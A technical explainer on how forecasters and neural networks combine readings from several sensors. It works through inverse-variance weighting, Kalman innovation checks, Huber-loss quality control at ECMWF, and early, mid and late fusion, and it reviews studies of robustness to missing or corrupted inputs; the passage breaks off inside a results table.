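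Humidity and wind sensors don't measure temperature, so a forecaster can't average their readings directly. *BioSync* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, Montgomery and Tavakkoli, 2026), a paper on classification from wearable sensors, extends the rule by treating each modality as a noisy view of one hidden state. The weights then apply to each modality's estimate of that state. The rule doesn't cover information that exists only in a combination of modalities, because the remaining sensors can't replace it.

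### Which sensor is wrong

To use these weights, someone has to know that A has changed. Extra noise shows up in A's record as hourly jumps too large to be real changes in the air. A constant offset doesn't affect the changes from one hour to the next, so it shows up only in the difference between A and B.

Even there, a fault is hard to see at first. When both thermometers are healthy, the difference between them has a variance of 1 + 4 = 5, or a standard deviation of 2.2 °C, so a single difference of 3 °C is unremarkable. The average difference over five hours has a standard deviation of only 1 °C, so an average of 3 °C would be unusual. But the same difference would appear if B were reading 3 °C too low, so more readings make the disagreement clearer without showing which thermometer is wrong.

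A third thermometer, C, can show whether A or B is faulty. If B and C agree but A differs from both, A is probably the faulty one. Taking the middle of the three readings applies this reasoning automatically. If A, B and C read 24, 21.2 and 20.8 °C, the middle reading is 21.2 °C, and it would still be 21.2 °C if A read 40 °C.

Such a vote works only if the sensors fail independently. The security firm Pen Test Partners describes how the Airbus A321 uses three sensors to measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, and votes among them to discount a bad one. The firm asks what happens if more than one fails with the same wrong value. Something close to that happened on an Airbus A320 that crashed off the French coast in 2008. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, water from a rinse had frozen inside two of the three sensors, which stuck at 4.2 and 3.7 degrees, ordinary values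 for cruising flight. The French accident investigation agency, BEA, states in *Synopsis, History of Flight and Organisation of the Investigation* that the two positions stayed the same until the end of the flight.

The crew then slowed the aircraft to test its automatic stall protection, but the two blocked sensors kept the protection from triggering. The third sensor still worked and set off a stall warning. A simple majority vote would have rejected that sensor because the two blocked ones agreed with each other. The investigators also cited the crew's lack of training for such test flights.

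Shared errors also limit weighted averages. If direct sun adds the same random error, with variance 1, to three thermometers on one mast, no set of weights that sum to 1 can bring the variance of the estimate below 1.

### Checking a reading against its forecast

A model of how the temperature changes can take the place of another thermometer. The Kalman filter, a standard algorithm in navigation and tracking, combines such a model with sensor readings. It keeps a running estimate and a variance for that estimate. In a made-up example, it handles one reading as follows:

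1. It forecasts the noon temperature as 20 °C, with an error variance of 4.
2. It subtracts this forecast from the thermometer's reading. The difference is the innovation. If the thermometer's error variance is 1, the innovation should have a variance of 4 + 1 = 5.
3. It squares the innovation, divides by 5 and compares the result, D², with a threshold.
4. If D² is below the threshold, it moves the estimate toward the reading by 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8 of the innovation. Otherwise it keeps the forecast.

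The 0.8 again comes from inverse-variance weighting, with the forecast in place of thermometer B. A reading of 21 °C gives D² = 0.2 and moves the estimate to 20.8 °C.

The threshold sets how often the filter rejects a good reading. For a single measurement, *Block 8 — Fault Detection, Integrity, and HMI*, a US Air Force Academy ECE course text, gives a threshold of 6.63 for false alarms on 1% of healthy readings and 8.83 for 0.3%. If the thermometer reads 14 °C at noon, D² is 36/5 = 7.2, which falls between the two. With the lower threshold the filter keeps 20 °C, and with the higher one it moves to 15.2 °C. Keeping 20 °C is badly wrong if a cold front has arrived, while moving to 15.2 °C is badly wrong if the thermometer has failed.

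In this example, the filter with the lower threshold accepts a cold reading an hour later. Its forecast becomes less certain because it has used no new reading, and if the variance rises from 4 to 7.2, a second reading of 14 °C gives a D² of only 4.4. The filter therefore adds a real front to its estimate an hour late, but it would also add false readings from a thermometer stuck at 14 °C after the same delay.

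The check works best on large, sudden errors. *FusionCore* (2026) describes a filter for locating robots that uses a separate threshold for each kind of sensor. A 500-metre jump in the satellite position gave a D² of 60,505 against a threshold of 16.27, so the filter rejected it.

#### Why drift gets through

Suppose instead that the thermometer starts reading 3 °C too high while the true temperature holds at 20 °C. The first innovation averages 3 °C, which gives a D² of 1.8, well below either threshold, so the filter accepts the reading and raises its estimate by 2.4 °C. If each forecast repeats the previous estimate, the next two innovations average 0.6 °C and 0.12 °C. They shrink because the estimate has moved toward the faulty readings, which hides the fault. Throughout, the filter reports an error variance of 0.8 because it calculates that figure from the assumed sensor noise, not the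 actual error.

In *A Performance Analysis of a Tightly Coupled GPS/Inertial System*, Lee and O’Laughlin simulated this problem in aircraft navigation by making the measured distance to one satellite drift at a steady rate. A drift of 2 metres per second pushed the innovation far outside its normal range, but at 0.2 metres per second or less, the innovation stayed within one or two standard deviations.

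They then tested two remedies. One averages the innovations over 10 and 30 minutes, so that random errors cancel and a steady one remains. The other runs extra filters that each leave out one satellite, and compares their positions with the full filter's. With a drift of 0.1 metres per second, both took about 25 minutes to detect the fault, by which time the distance was wrong by about 150 metres. Both identified the faulty satellite in every case, which the full filter's position alone could not have done.

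Lowering the threshold would catch some drifts sooner but cause more false alarms. If the filter estimates its noise levels from the readings it accepts, a lower threshold also makes it underestimate them more. *Selection-Induced Contraction of Innovation Statistics in Gated Kalman Filters* (Or, 2025) derives how much the accepted innovations understate the true variance. For a single measurement, the understatement is 8% with a threshold of 6.63 and 23% with a threshold of 4. Underestimating the noise makes the check stricter and can lead the filter to reject more good readings. The paper's correction divides the measured variance by the expected shrinkage factor.

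#### What to do with a suspect reading

Rejecting the sensor is only one possible response to a failed check. USAFA ECE also lists raising the sensor's assumed variance, estimating its offset as an extra unknown, and readmitting it after its innovations have been normal for a while. Raising the variance corresponds to the best weights for noise in the table above, and estimating the offset corresponds to subtracting the 3 °C. A model that routes around a modality needs to readmit it after a repair.

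*Outlier-robust Kalman Filtering through Generalised Bayes* (2024) replaces the accept-or-reject decision with a continuous weighting, which gives a reading less influence the farther it lies from the forecast. With normally distributed errors, this is the same as raising the reading's variance. If the thermometer's variance rises from 1 to 9, its reading gets a weight of 4/13, the same 0.31 as before.

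### Robust losses in weather forecasting

Weather services face the same choice with millions of readings. Before each forecast, they estimate the current state of the atmosphere by combining new observations with a recent short-range forecast, called the background. This step is called data assimilation, and the resulting estimate is called the analysis. Holm (2014), in *Variational Quality Control*, a lecture at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), notes that when errors are normally distributed, an observation's weight depends only on the error variances of the background and the observation, not on the observed value, so a wildly wrong reading gets the same weight as a good one.

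A first safeguard is the background check, which rejects a reading if it lies too many standard deviations from the background, the same test as the Kalman innovation check. Tavolato and Isaksen (2014), in *On the use of a Huber norm for observation quality control*, report that ECMWF's limit was around five standard deviations until 2009. Readings that pass then go through variational quality control, which adjusts their weights during the analysis.

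ECMWF's older version of this method assumed that each reading is either good, with normally distributed errors, or a gross error that could take any value with equal probability. If A is the share of gross errors expected in advance, N the normal density at the observed departure and G the flat density, the weight is the probability that the reading is good:

weight = (1 − A) × N / ((1 − A) × N + A × G).

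The newer version uses the Huber loss, which penalises a departure d by d² when |d| is at most a limit c, and by 2c|d| − c² beyond it. Beyond c, the penalty grows linearly, so a reading's influence on the analysis stops increasing with distance. Its weight there is c/|d| relative to the ordinary squared loss.

The table compares the two for an example in which 1% of readings are gross errors, spread evenly over ±10 standard deviations, and c is one standard deviation.

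| Departure (standard deviations) | Normal plus flat | Huber |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.003 | 0.20 |
| 6 | 0.00001 | 0.17 |

*Robust data assimilation using L1 and Huber norms* (Rao, Sandu and colleagues, 2015) builds the Huber loss directly into the assimilation. In the noon example, the ordinary estimate is the temperature x that minimises (x − 20)²/4 + (x − 14)², which is 15.2 °C. Replacing the second term with the Huber loss gives 16 °C. If the thermometer had read −10 °C, the ordinary estimate would be −4 °C, but the Huber estimate would still be 16 °C. However wrong the reading is, it can't move the Huber estimate more than 4 °C from 20 °C.

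#### Storms that looked like faults

The choice between these methods depends on whether outliers are mostly gross errors or mostly real weather. Tavolato and Isaksen examined 18 months of departures, the differences between observations and the background forecast. Gross errors unrelated to the weather should be about equally common at every size of departure. But for most instruments, once stations with persistent problems had been removed, departures became steadily rarer as they grew larger, as the Huber loss assumes. They conclude that most outliers carry useful information. Departures also include errors in the background, which supports their conclusion because a large departure may mean that the forecast is wrong.

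The storm Martin reached France on 27 December 1999, and the forecast had it too weak and in the wrong place. Tavolato and Isaksen found that ERA-Interim, a later reconstruction of past weather that used the older quality control, had rejected most pressure readings near the storm's centre. A manual analysis showed that all the French readings were correct. Using the Huber loss and relaxing the background limit to about 15 standard deviations moved the centre west, in agreement with the stations. Holm reports that the lowest pressure in the analysis fell from 970 hPa to 968 hPa after the change, compared with a lowest reading of 963.5 hPa.

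For Lothar, a storm one day earlier, the same change lowered the model's minimum pressure only from 978.0 to 976.9 hPa, compared with an observed 962.4 hPa. A finer model grid lowered the model's minimum to 974.3 hPa, so the rejected readings explain only part of the gap.

Rejecting readings can also spoil a forecast days later. In June 2008, ECMWF's five-day forecast for Europe was exceptionally poor. Tavolato and Isaksen traced this to rejected balloon and aircraft readings over North America, most of them just outside the limits. Using those readings greatly improved the forecast. Over a three-month test, the average gain was small in the northern mid-latitudes, including Europe, and there was none in the southern mid-latitudes.

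Huber weights can still give too little weight to a correct but extreme reading. If a front has brought the temperature down to 14 °C, the 16 °C estimate is too high. Agreement between sensors reduces this error. If a second thermometer also reads 14 °C, the Huber estimate falls to 14.7 °C.

But the same arithmetic makes the method vulnerable to drift, because repeated readings from one faulty sensor also agree. During testing at ECMWF, an isolated Antarctic station reported pressure every hour with an almost constant error of 18 hPa, probably because its recorded altitude was wrong. The background check rejected nearly all its readings at first, but then a few fell within the relaxed limit. Each had a small weight, but together they pulled the analysis toward the station's readings, which made the next ones look more plausible. After five rounds, the background had moved about 8 hPa in the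 wrong direction.

ECMWF had a separate program for correcting station offsets, but its limit was 15 hPa. As a result, it started correcting only after the analysis had moved, and then removed just 9 hPa. With a 25 hPa limit, the program removed 17 hPa and the problem disappeared. Tavolato and Isaksen noticed the fault only because they had another analysis for comparison.

### What a learned forecaster has to infer

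All these rules rely on information that engineers supply, such as each sensor's variance and the forecast's uncertainty. A learned forecaster usually receives only the readings, so it would have to infer the rest. It could estimate noise from the scatter within the input window. To detect an offset, it would need to have learned how the modalities normally relate and detect that one no longer fits. It would also need to estimate which sensors might fail together and how much the weather could plausibly have changed since the last good reading.

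Training on healthy records does not teach the model to adjust its weights. If thermometer A's variance is always 1, a fixed weight of 0.8 is optimal, and the training data contain no case in which that weight should change. Even a mechanism that can vary its weights may not do so usefully. In classification experiments by Sajjadi Mohammadabadi and colleagues, learned attention weights stayed nearly equal and did not track sensor reliability.

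Training on faulty data doesn't guarantee that a model will learn to discount a sensor when it is noisy, either. Suppose A is noisy, with variance 9, in half of the training examples. A model that can't tell which half it is in does best by giving A a fixed weight of 4/9, or about 0.44, based on the average variance of 5. Its error is 1.43 when A is healthy and 3.01 when A is noisy. The error with a noisy A is about half the 5.92 of the model trained on healthy data, even though the weight never changes in response to a fault.

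A model that recognises the noise and adjusts its weights has an error of 0.8 when A is healthy and 2.77 when A is noisy, both lower than the fixed-weight model's errors. Yet its degradation ratio is higher, at 3.5 compared with 2.1. Only the adaptive model relies less on A when A is noisy. When A's reading rises by 1 °C, the adaptive estimate rises by 0.8 °C if A is healthy and by 0.31 °C if it is noisy, while the fixed-weight estimate rises by 0.44 °C in both cases.

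## How corruption passes through early, mid and late fusion

A network can weigh a faulty thermometer's readings against those of the other instruments only at the stage where it combines them, and that stage differs between designs. Let x₁, x₂ and x₃ be the morning's temperature, humidity and wind readings, and f the forecast.

- Early fusion: f = F(x₁, x₂, x₃). One network receives all the readings side by side.
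- Mid fusion: f = G(φ₁(x₁), φ₂(x₂), φ₃(x₃)). A separate encoder φ turns each modality into a list of numbers, its features, and a shared network G combines the lists.
- Late fusion: f = w₁f₁(x₁) + w₂f₂(x₂) + w₃f₃(x₃), with weights that sum to 1. Each modality has a complete forecaster of its own, and the model averages their forecasts.

Many papers use "late fusion" for a network that joins features and then processes them in shared layers. Here that counts as mid fusion because, unlike a fixed average, shared layers can still change how much each modality contributes.

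### One faulty reading in each design

In early fusion, a sensor error mixes with the clean readings in the first layer. Suppose the thermometer reads 24 °C when the air is at 21 °C, and one unit of that layer computes 0.5 × temperature − 0.1 × humidity. At 60% humidity, the error raises the unit's output from 4.5 to 6. A fall in humidity to 45% with a correct thermometer would produce the same output, so later layers can't separate the two cases using this unit alone. With a second unit that has different coefficients, they could separate the cases and recover the clean humidity reading, but the network has to learn to do this.

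In mid fusion, the fault changes only the temperature features, so the humidity and wind features reach G intact. The temperature encoder may also give G a measure of how reliable the readings are, such as how much they scatter. Once G's first layer has mixed the features, its later layers have the same problem as in early fusion.

In late fusion, only the temperature forecaster receives the faulty reading. If it repeats the last value, its forecast rises by 3 °C. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the final forecast rises by 1.5 °C. In general, the fault changes the forecast by

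w₁ × (f₁(faulty x₁) − f₁(clean x₁)).

No layer follows the average, so nothing can remove this error. Fixed weights shrink every temperature error by the same factor, so if the thermometer read 60 °C too high, the forecast would rise by 30 °C.

Late fusion has a simple remedy for sensor dropout. If a presence mask shows that the temperature readings are missing, the model can drop the temperature forecaster and rescale the other two weights to 0.6 and 0.4. The combined forecast is still usable because each remaining forecaster produces a usable forecast on its own. An early-fusion network can't do this because it has no separate forecaster for each input.

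### What separate processing gives up

An average of separate forecasts can't represent an effect that depends on two modalities together. Suppose the air cools by 8 °C overnight when it is both dry and calm, and by 2 °C otherwise, and that the four combinations of dry or humid and calm or windy are equally common. The best late-fusion model forecasts 6.5 °C of cooling for dry, calm nights, 3.5 °C for the two mixed cases and 0.5 °C for humid, windy nights, so every forecast is wrong by 1.5 °C. A network that receives both readings together could forecast all four cases correctly.

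The same limit means that late fusion with fixed weights can't compensate for a corrupted modality by relying more on the others. The humidity term contains no temperature readings, so humidity has the same effect on the forecast whether or not the thermometer works. The temperature forecaster might learn to respond less when its own readings scatter wildly, but the model still can't give humidity and wind more weight. It also can't detect an offset that shows up only when temperature and humidity are compared. Weights that vary with the input, which a later section covers, can remove these limits.

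Early and mid fusion can make such comparisons, but the design alone doesn't ensure that they will. If every layer is linear, all three designs can compute the same forecasts, and an offset in the thermometer adds the same error in each. Any difference between them must come from the nonlinear layers and training.

### The case for late fusion

Gong, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal Negative Learning*, argue that late fusion is more robust because a noisy modality can't corrupt features that it shares with the others. They also derive a guarantee for classification, where each modality gives every class a score and the model averages the scores. Let m be a modality's score for the correct class minus its score for the closest rival, and s the most that this margin can change per unit of change in the input. With two modalities, no perturbation smaller than

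(w₁m₁ + w₂m₂) / √((w₁s₁)² + (w₂s₂)²)

can overturn a correct answer. With margins of 4 and 2, equal weights and s = 1 for both, the limit is 4.2. The stronger modality alone would give 4, so adding the weaker one helps slightly. The formula covers only late fusion, however, so it doesn't show that the other designs do worse. It also has no direct counterpart in forecasting, where there is no class boundary and every change in the output affects the error.

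Their experiments are all classification tasks. In one, the researchers add noise to the images in social media posts and blank out text, and models judge each post's sentiment from its image and text. They compare late fusion with three mid-fusion methods that use the same backbone networks. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model | Clean | Noise level 5 | Noise level 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
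| Image alone | 64.1 | 49.4 | 45.0 |
| Text alone | 75.6 | 69.5 | 47.4 |
| Late fusion, equal weights | 76.9 | 63.5 | 55.2 |
| Mid fusion, Deep CCA | 76.5 | 63.6 | 53.9 |
| Mid fusion, LFM | 77.3 | 66.5 | 57.8 |
| Mid fusion, SUFA | 78.2 | 71.4 | 59.1 |
| Late fusion with negative learning | 79.5 | 74.0 | 63.0 |

At noise level 5, plain late fusion is six points worse than using the text alone, because the poor image predictions still get half the weight. Two of the three mid-fusion methods beat it at every noise level. Late fusion performs best only with negative learning, an extra training loss that uses the modality with the more reliable prediction on each example to train the other on which classes are wrong. The gain comes from this loss, not from where the model combines its inputs. The loss would need a new form for temperature forecasts, which have no classes to rule out.

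### The same layers in three arrangements

Kontras, Chatzichristos and colleagues (2023), in *CoRe-Sleep*, come closer to isolating the place of fusion. Their task is also classification. The model assigns a sleep stage to each 30-second window of a night's recording, using brain activity (EEG) and eye movements (EOG). They built three networks from the same kind of transformer layers:

- The early-fusion network processes both signals in one shared encoder, where every part of one signal can influence every part of the other.
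- The mid-fusion network has an encoder for each signal and adds their features together just before the classifier.
- The third network, CoRe, also has separate encoders, but they exchange information along the way.

Kontras and colleagues studied real noise by picking out patients for whom one signal was very noisy for more than 40% of the recording. The noisy signal was usually the EEG, and in one example they suspect that an electrode was coming loose. They also tested the networks with one signal removed.

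Each cell below gives the accuracy in percent, first without and then with two added training losses. One loss requires the network to predict the sleep stage from each signal alone, and the other requires it to match EEG and EOG windows from the same moment.

| Test | Early | Mid | CoRe |
|---|---|---|---|
| All patients, both signals | 89.1 → 89.5 | 89.1 → 89.3 | 89.1 → 89.5 |
| Patients with one very noisy signal | 77.9 → 83.1 | 81.7 → 83.8 | 79.5 → 84.0 |
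| EOG removed | 58.0 → 87.1 | 85.4 → 88.0 | 64.7 → 88.2 |
| EEG removed | 43.6 → 83.4 | 75.4 → 85.2 | 28.3 → 85.3 |

With both signals, the three networks were equally accurate, so ordinary testing would not have shown a difference between them. When they were trained without the extra losses, removing a signal hurt the two networks whose encoders mix the signals far more than it hurt the third. On the noisy recordings, those two also did worse than a separate model that used only the EOG, which reached 80.6%, so they would have done better by ignoring the EEG.

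The extra losses removed most of these gaps. The mid-fusion network's lead over early fusion fell from 27.4 to 0.9 points with the EOG removed, and from 3.8 to 0.7 points on the noisy recordings. Where the network fused the signals mattered mainly when training did not require it to work from one signal.

The evidence is weaker for noise than for missing signals. Each of the three test splits had at most 27 noisy recordings, and the early-fusion result varied between splits by almost as much as it differed from the mid-fusion result. All three networks trained on the same recordings, but the mid-fusion network probably has more parameters than the early-fusion network, because it has an encoder for each signal instead of a single encoder.

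### When earlier fusion does better

An older result points the other way. In *On the Benefits of Early Fusion in Multimodal Representation Learning*, Barnum, Talukder and Yue (2020) classified digits from a handwritten image and a spoken recording. They combined the two in the first layer, in the second layer or just before the final layers. In the main experiment, they trained every version on the same noisy data, with signal-to-noise ratios of 0.5 for audio and 0.25 for images, and then tested each one at many other noise levels.

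Fusion in the first layer was at least as accurate as fusion before the final layers at every noise level tested. It also beat second-layer fusion, except when the audio was much noisier than in training and the images were fairly clear. The mechanics above may explain this exception, since first-layer fusion mixes the noisy audio into the clearer image before any layer has processed the image alone. Barnum and colleagues suggest that first-layer fusion does better elsewhere because it encourages the network to use both inputs.

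The advantage of first-layer fusion also depended on the noise in training. In three of four further training settings, it beat fusion before the final layers only when the test audio had a signal-to-noise ratio above 1. The two networks also used different layers. The first-layer network processes the image again at each step of the recording, while the later-fusion network passes it through ordinary convolutional layers, so part of the gain may come from the extra processing. The study is now mainly of historical interest, as an early sign that keeping the modalities separate for longer doesn't always make a network more robust.

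*Pre-Logit Decoder Fusion for Five-Modality Segmentation with Unaligned T/UV Auxiliaries* (Brenner, Reyes and colleagues) found a similar split in image segmentation, the task of labelling every pixel. Both of its designs count as mid fusion. One adds thermal and ultraviolet features to the main colour and depth features at every stage of the encoder. The other adds them only after each stream has passed through its own decoder. Both use the same type of backbone and similar learned gates. On clean images, the design that fuses earlier scored 85.8 out of 100 on a measure of overlap with the correct labels, and the other scored 82.3. The table shows how many points each lost when one input was noisy or missing.

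| Input | Noisy: earlier / later fusion | Missing: earlier / later fusion |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 42.8 / 30.6 | 71.5 / 57.9 |
| Depth | 1.7 / 3.4 | 48.0 / 45.3 |
| Thermal | 47.4 / 11.1 | 54.1 / 21.3 |
| Ultraviolet | 3.0 / 6.8 | 25.7 / 26.2 |

Averaged over the four inputs, the earlier-fusion design lost 23.7 points under noise and the later-fusion design lost 13.0. Most of that gap comes from the thermal camera. The earlier design also lost far more when the thermal images were missing, so it had probably come to depend on them more. For ultraviolet, the two designs lost about the same when the input was removed, and the earlier design lost less under noise. Where a network fuses its inputs can therefore affect how much it relies on each sensor, as well as how errors spread. The later design also needs about five times as much computation, so the comparison doesn't isolate either effect.

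### Beam prediction with missing and degraded sensors

Hosseini, Vuckovic and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multimodal mmWave Beam Prediction under Sensor Degradation*, tested a wider range of sensor faults. In their task, a roadside base station has to choose the best of 64 directions for sending a narrow radio beam to a moving vehicle. The model uses five consecutive frames each from a camera and a LiDAR (a laser scanner that maps the surroundings), plus two GPS positions from the vehicle.

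Beam prediction here means classifying the current state rather than forecasting, because the last camera and LiDAR frames come from the same moment as the beam the model has to choose. Only the GPS positions are older, by three and four steps, and the researchers extrapolate them to the present.

In the early-fusion design, the camera frame, a LiDAR map and a map marking the vehicle's position become layers of a single image, which one network processes. In the other design, each modality has its own encoder, and a shared network combines their features. Hosseini and colleagues call this late fusion, but it is mid fusion in this report's terms.

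#### Two ways of training on faults

The simpler scheme is a form of modality dropout that masks whole modalities. For the three-sensor models, each training example has a 15% chance of having all of one modality's values set to zero. A harsher version can remove two modalities at once.

The other scheme leaves half of the examples clean. In 20% it degrades one modality, in 20% it removes one, and in 10% it removes one and degrades another. The degradations are:

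- **Camera:** random noise, missing pixels, a blocked rectangle, blur, excess brightness, fog and missing frames. Fog blends each pixel value v toward white, as (1 − λ)v + 255λ.
- **LiDAR:** random noise, a blocked rectangle, missing frames, and the loss of 40% of the occupied cells in the map.
- **GPS:** a constant offset, a growing offset and a frozen position.

In most of the tests, the mid-fusion models also have an extra loss for each branch, which the early-fusion models lack. This loss requires every modality to predict the beam by itself, much like the first of the two losses in CoRe-Sleep. The table gives results on clean data, and "top 3" counts an answer as correct if the best beam is among the model's three highest-ranked predictions.

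| Model | Parameters | Extra training | Top 1 | Top 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera alone | 389,000 | none | 47% | 85% |
| Early fusion | 390,000 | none | 49% | 87% |
| Early fusion | 390,000 | masking | 47% | 85% |
| Mid fusion | 837,000 | none | 48% | 86% |
| Mid fusion | 850,000 | branch losses | 48% | 87% |
| Mid fusion | 850,000 | branch losses, masking | 50% | 87% |
| Mid fusion | 850,000 | branch losses, degradation | 49% | 86% |

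Hosseini and colleagues report that their mid-fusion design outperforms early fusion, but their best mid-fusion model leads only when trained with both masking and the branch losses. Without extra training, early fusion is one point ahead with fewer than half the parameters. These differences matter little for the radio link, because every model in the table chooses a beam that delivers about 98% of the best beam's power.

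#### Results under faults

Removing the camera or the GPS made the early-fusion model perform much worse, but training it with one modality masked at a time recovered much of the lost performance. The mid-fusion model trained without masking did poorly with one or two modalities missing, and worst without both camera and LiDAR. Training it with one or two modalities masked made it more stable. These tests can't rank the two designs because the models were trained with different masking.

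Hosseini and colleagues applied the degradation scheme only to mid fusion. The scheme improved accuracy under every fault they tested, with the largest gain, 32 percentage points, when the LiDAR was missing and the camera blurred. The model trained with the scheme also outperformed the one trained without it under faults more severe than those in training, such as blur over 40 × 40 pixels instead of 7 × 7, or the loss of 70% of LiDAR cells instead of 40%. On 100 consecutive clean samples, its top-3 accuracy was 76%, compared with 69% for the other model, and its longest run of correct answers was 32, compared with 16. These results come from a single split of the data into training and test sets.

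The researchers also measured how much the probability of the correct beam dropped when they removed each modality. Training on masked or degraded inputs made these drops smaller and more even across modalities, which they interpret as less dependence on any one sensor. A model could produce the same result by relying less on every sensor at all times, or by switching to the others when one disappears. Only switching would be routing, and the measurement doesn't show which of the two occurred.

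### What the place of fusion explains

The clearest effect of where fusion happens appears in CoRe-Sleep's results with a missing signal. Networks with the same kind of layers and the same training data differed by at least 27 points when trained only to make a joint prediction. No comparison shows an effect this large for noisy signals without another explanation, such as unequal computation.

Early fusion is hard to compare with mid fusion because it has no separate encoders to keep the same. *A Comparison of Fusion Techniques for Multi-Modal Human Activity Recognition* (2026) changes only the step that combines the encoders' features, so any difference in accuracy comes from that step, but this design has to leave out early fusion. Model size is easier to match. *MuteBench* (2026), a set of classification tests with missing inputs, compares three fusion models adjusted to similar capacity.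 With half of the inputs missing, they scored 0.80, 0.74 and 0.70 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. So size doesn't explain all the differences between fusion designs, at least when inputs are missing.

#### Evidence from forecasting

The closest forecasting work to these comparisons is about channels rather than modalities. *The Capacity and Robustness Trade-off* (2023) distinguishes channel-dependent models, which forecast each channel from the history of all channels, from channel-independent models, which forecast each channel from its own history alone. In a channel-independent model, a fault in one road detector can't affect another detector's forecast, but the model also can't use one detector's readings to improve the forecast for another.

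The traffic forecaster of Shabanpour and colleagues, described earlier, is channel-dependent and mixes its inputs at the feature level. Just before pooling, their repair replaces each dead detector's features with an estimate from the working detectors, leaving the raw filler unchanged. On the network where the pooled model had fallen behind separate forecasts with half the detectors dead, the repaired model stayed 42.0% ahead of them. When they kept the trained weights fixed and compared results with and without the replacement, most of the benefit came from the replacement rather than the accompanying masked training. This is good evidence that dead detectors harmed the forecasts through their features.

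*Different Timescales, Different Signals* (2026) combines camera and weather data to predict whether landmarks will be visible to a webcam. When the weather data were missing, the fused model's accuracy one day ahead fell from 0.84 to 0.23, because its training data had no missing values and it treated the gap as zeros. Switching to a camera-only model or training with one modality removed limited the loss to what the weather data had contributed. The experiment varied the training and the fallback, but not the stage at which the modalities were fused.

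Valencia and colleagues compare OmniField with mid fusion, but none of the other forecasting studies here compares fusion at different stages. It is therefore unknown whether a drifting thermometer would harm a weather forecast more in an early-fusion network than in a mid-fusion one of the same size, trained on the same data.

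## Training on missing and corrupted inputs

A network can compare its inputs only where its design allows, and training determines how much it relies on each one. In CoRe-Sleep, adding two training losses removed most of the differences between fusion designs. A more common method is modality dropout, which hides whole modalities during training so that the network learns to predict without them.

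### How modality dropout works

Each training step has four parts:

1. Draw a random mask that marks each modality as kept or hidden, usually keeping at least one.
2. Replace the hidden modalities with zeros or with a learned symbol for missing data.
3. Make a forecast and compute its error against the true target, which stays the same.
4. Adjust the network's weights to reduce that error, then repeat with new examples and a new mask.

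The method goes back to ModDrop, which Neverova and colleagues developed in the mid-2010s to classify gestures from video, body pose and sound.

In the earlier example, the random errors of thermometers A and B have variances of 1 and 4. Suppose the true temperature has a variance of 16 around its seasonal average. Each reading is given as a departure from that average, and a missing reading is entered as 0. The model estimates the true departure as a × A + b × B. Training without dropout gives a = 0.76 and b = 0.19. If A then goes missing, the estimate is only 0.19 × B, which is far too close to the average.

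Now suppose that training hides A in a quarter of the examples and B in another quarter. A model without a presence mask must use the same two weights in every case, and the best ones are a = 0.66 and b = 0.45. The weight on B rises because B is sometimes the only input, and the weight on A falls because the estimate would otherwise overshoot when both are present. A model with a mask can instead learn separate weights for each case: 0.76 and 0.19 with both thermometers, 0.94 for A alone and 0.8 for B alone.

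The table gives each model's mean squared error. In the last two columns, A is faulty, but the mask still marks it as present.

| Training | Both healthy | A missing | A noisy (variance 9) | A reads 3 °C too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No dropout | 0.76 | 10.6 | 5.4 | 6.0 |
| Dropout without a mask | 1.43 | 5.7 | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| Dropout with a mask | 0.76 | 3.2 | 5.4 | 6.0 |

Dropout nearly doubles the error on clean inputs when the model has no mask showing which inputs are missing. Adding the mask eliminates that increase here, although a real network needs enough capacity and data to learn every combination of missing inputs.

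The model with a mask performs best when A is missing, but when A is wrong it does no better than the model in the first row, which wasn't trained to handle faults. Its weights depend on the mask, which doesn't change when A is wrong. Training didn't reward it for detecting implausible readings, because every reading it received was sound. The model without a mask does slightly better with a faulty A only because it always relies less on A.

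A noisy reading from A, unlike a missing one, may still be marked as present in the mask. The network can then adjust its weights only by finding signs of noise in the readings themselves. If it can't, it learns one compromise weight, as in the earlier example where A was noisy half the time. What it learns also depends on the faults in its training data. In SensorFault-Bench, training with random perturbations helped mainly where noise did the most damage.

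### MAESTRO's treatment of missing sensors

*MAESTRO* (Mohapatra, Sui and colleagues, 2025) combines modality dropout with an architecture built for missing sensors. All its experiments are classification tasks, such as recognising stress or physical activity from wearable sensors.

MAESTRO first turns each series into symbols. It normalises the readings, averages them over short segments and assigns each average to one of 20 ranges, with an extra symbol for missing data. For example, morning temperatures of 12, 13, 15, 18, 20 and 21 °C, averaged in pairs, give 12.5, 16.5 and 20.5 °C. With three ranges instead of 20, these become low, middle, high. If the thermometer sticks at 15 °C after the third reading, the symbols are low, high, high, because normalisation stretches the smaller spread of temperatures. The missing-data symbol doesn't appear because the stuck readings aren't marked as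 missing. If the normalisation uses each window's own mean, as the paper's notation suggests, adding 3 °C to every reading doesn't change the symbols.

Training starts with complete examples. After a warm-up, the probability of hiding each modality rises linearly to a maximum:

p(t) = p_max × (t − t_warm) / (t_end − t_warm),

where t counts passes through the training data. With a maximum of 40%, a warm-up of 10 passes and an end point of 50, the probability is 20% at pass 30.

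Each modality then has its own sparse-attention encoder. Ordinary attention compares every position in a series with every other. Sparse attention samples some of these comparisons and keeps the positions that match a few others much more strongly than average. A small network sets how much attention each modality gets based only on which modalities are present, so a noisy thermometer gets as much as one that works properly. A second sparse attention stage compares positions across modalities and has access to the values.

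The result goes to a mixture-of-experts layer, which contains several subnetworks, called experts, and a router that chooses among them. Zheng, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Positioning the Role of Mixture-of-Expert in Multimodal Learning*, a survey, write the general form for an input h as

output = h + the sum over i of mᵢ × gᵢ × Eᵢ(h),

where Eᵢ is an expert, gᵢ is the router's score for it, and mᵢ is 1 for the chosen experts and 0 for the rest. MAESTRO normally chooses one expert for each token, a short piece of the combined sequence.

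#### Results with missing modalities

Mohapatra and colleagues compared MAESTRO with three models designed for missing modalities and with a standard transformer trained with MAESTRO's dropout schedule. Each cell gives accuracy with all modalities and then with 40% missing. WESAD has ten modalities and three classes of emotional state, and DaliaHAR has five modalities and seven activities.

| Model | WESAD | DaliaHAR |
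|---|---|---|
| Transformer with dropout | 0.67 → 0.61 | 0.72 → 0.61 |
| FlexMoE | 0.71 → 0.59 | 0.70 → 0.37 |
| FuseMoE | 0.48 → 0.39 | 0.78 → 0.40 |
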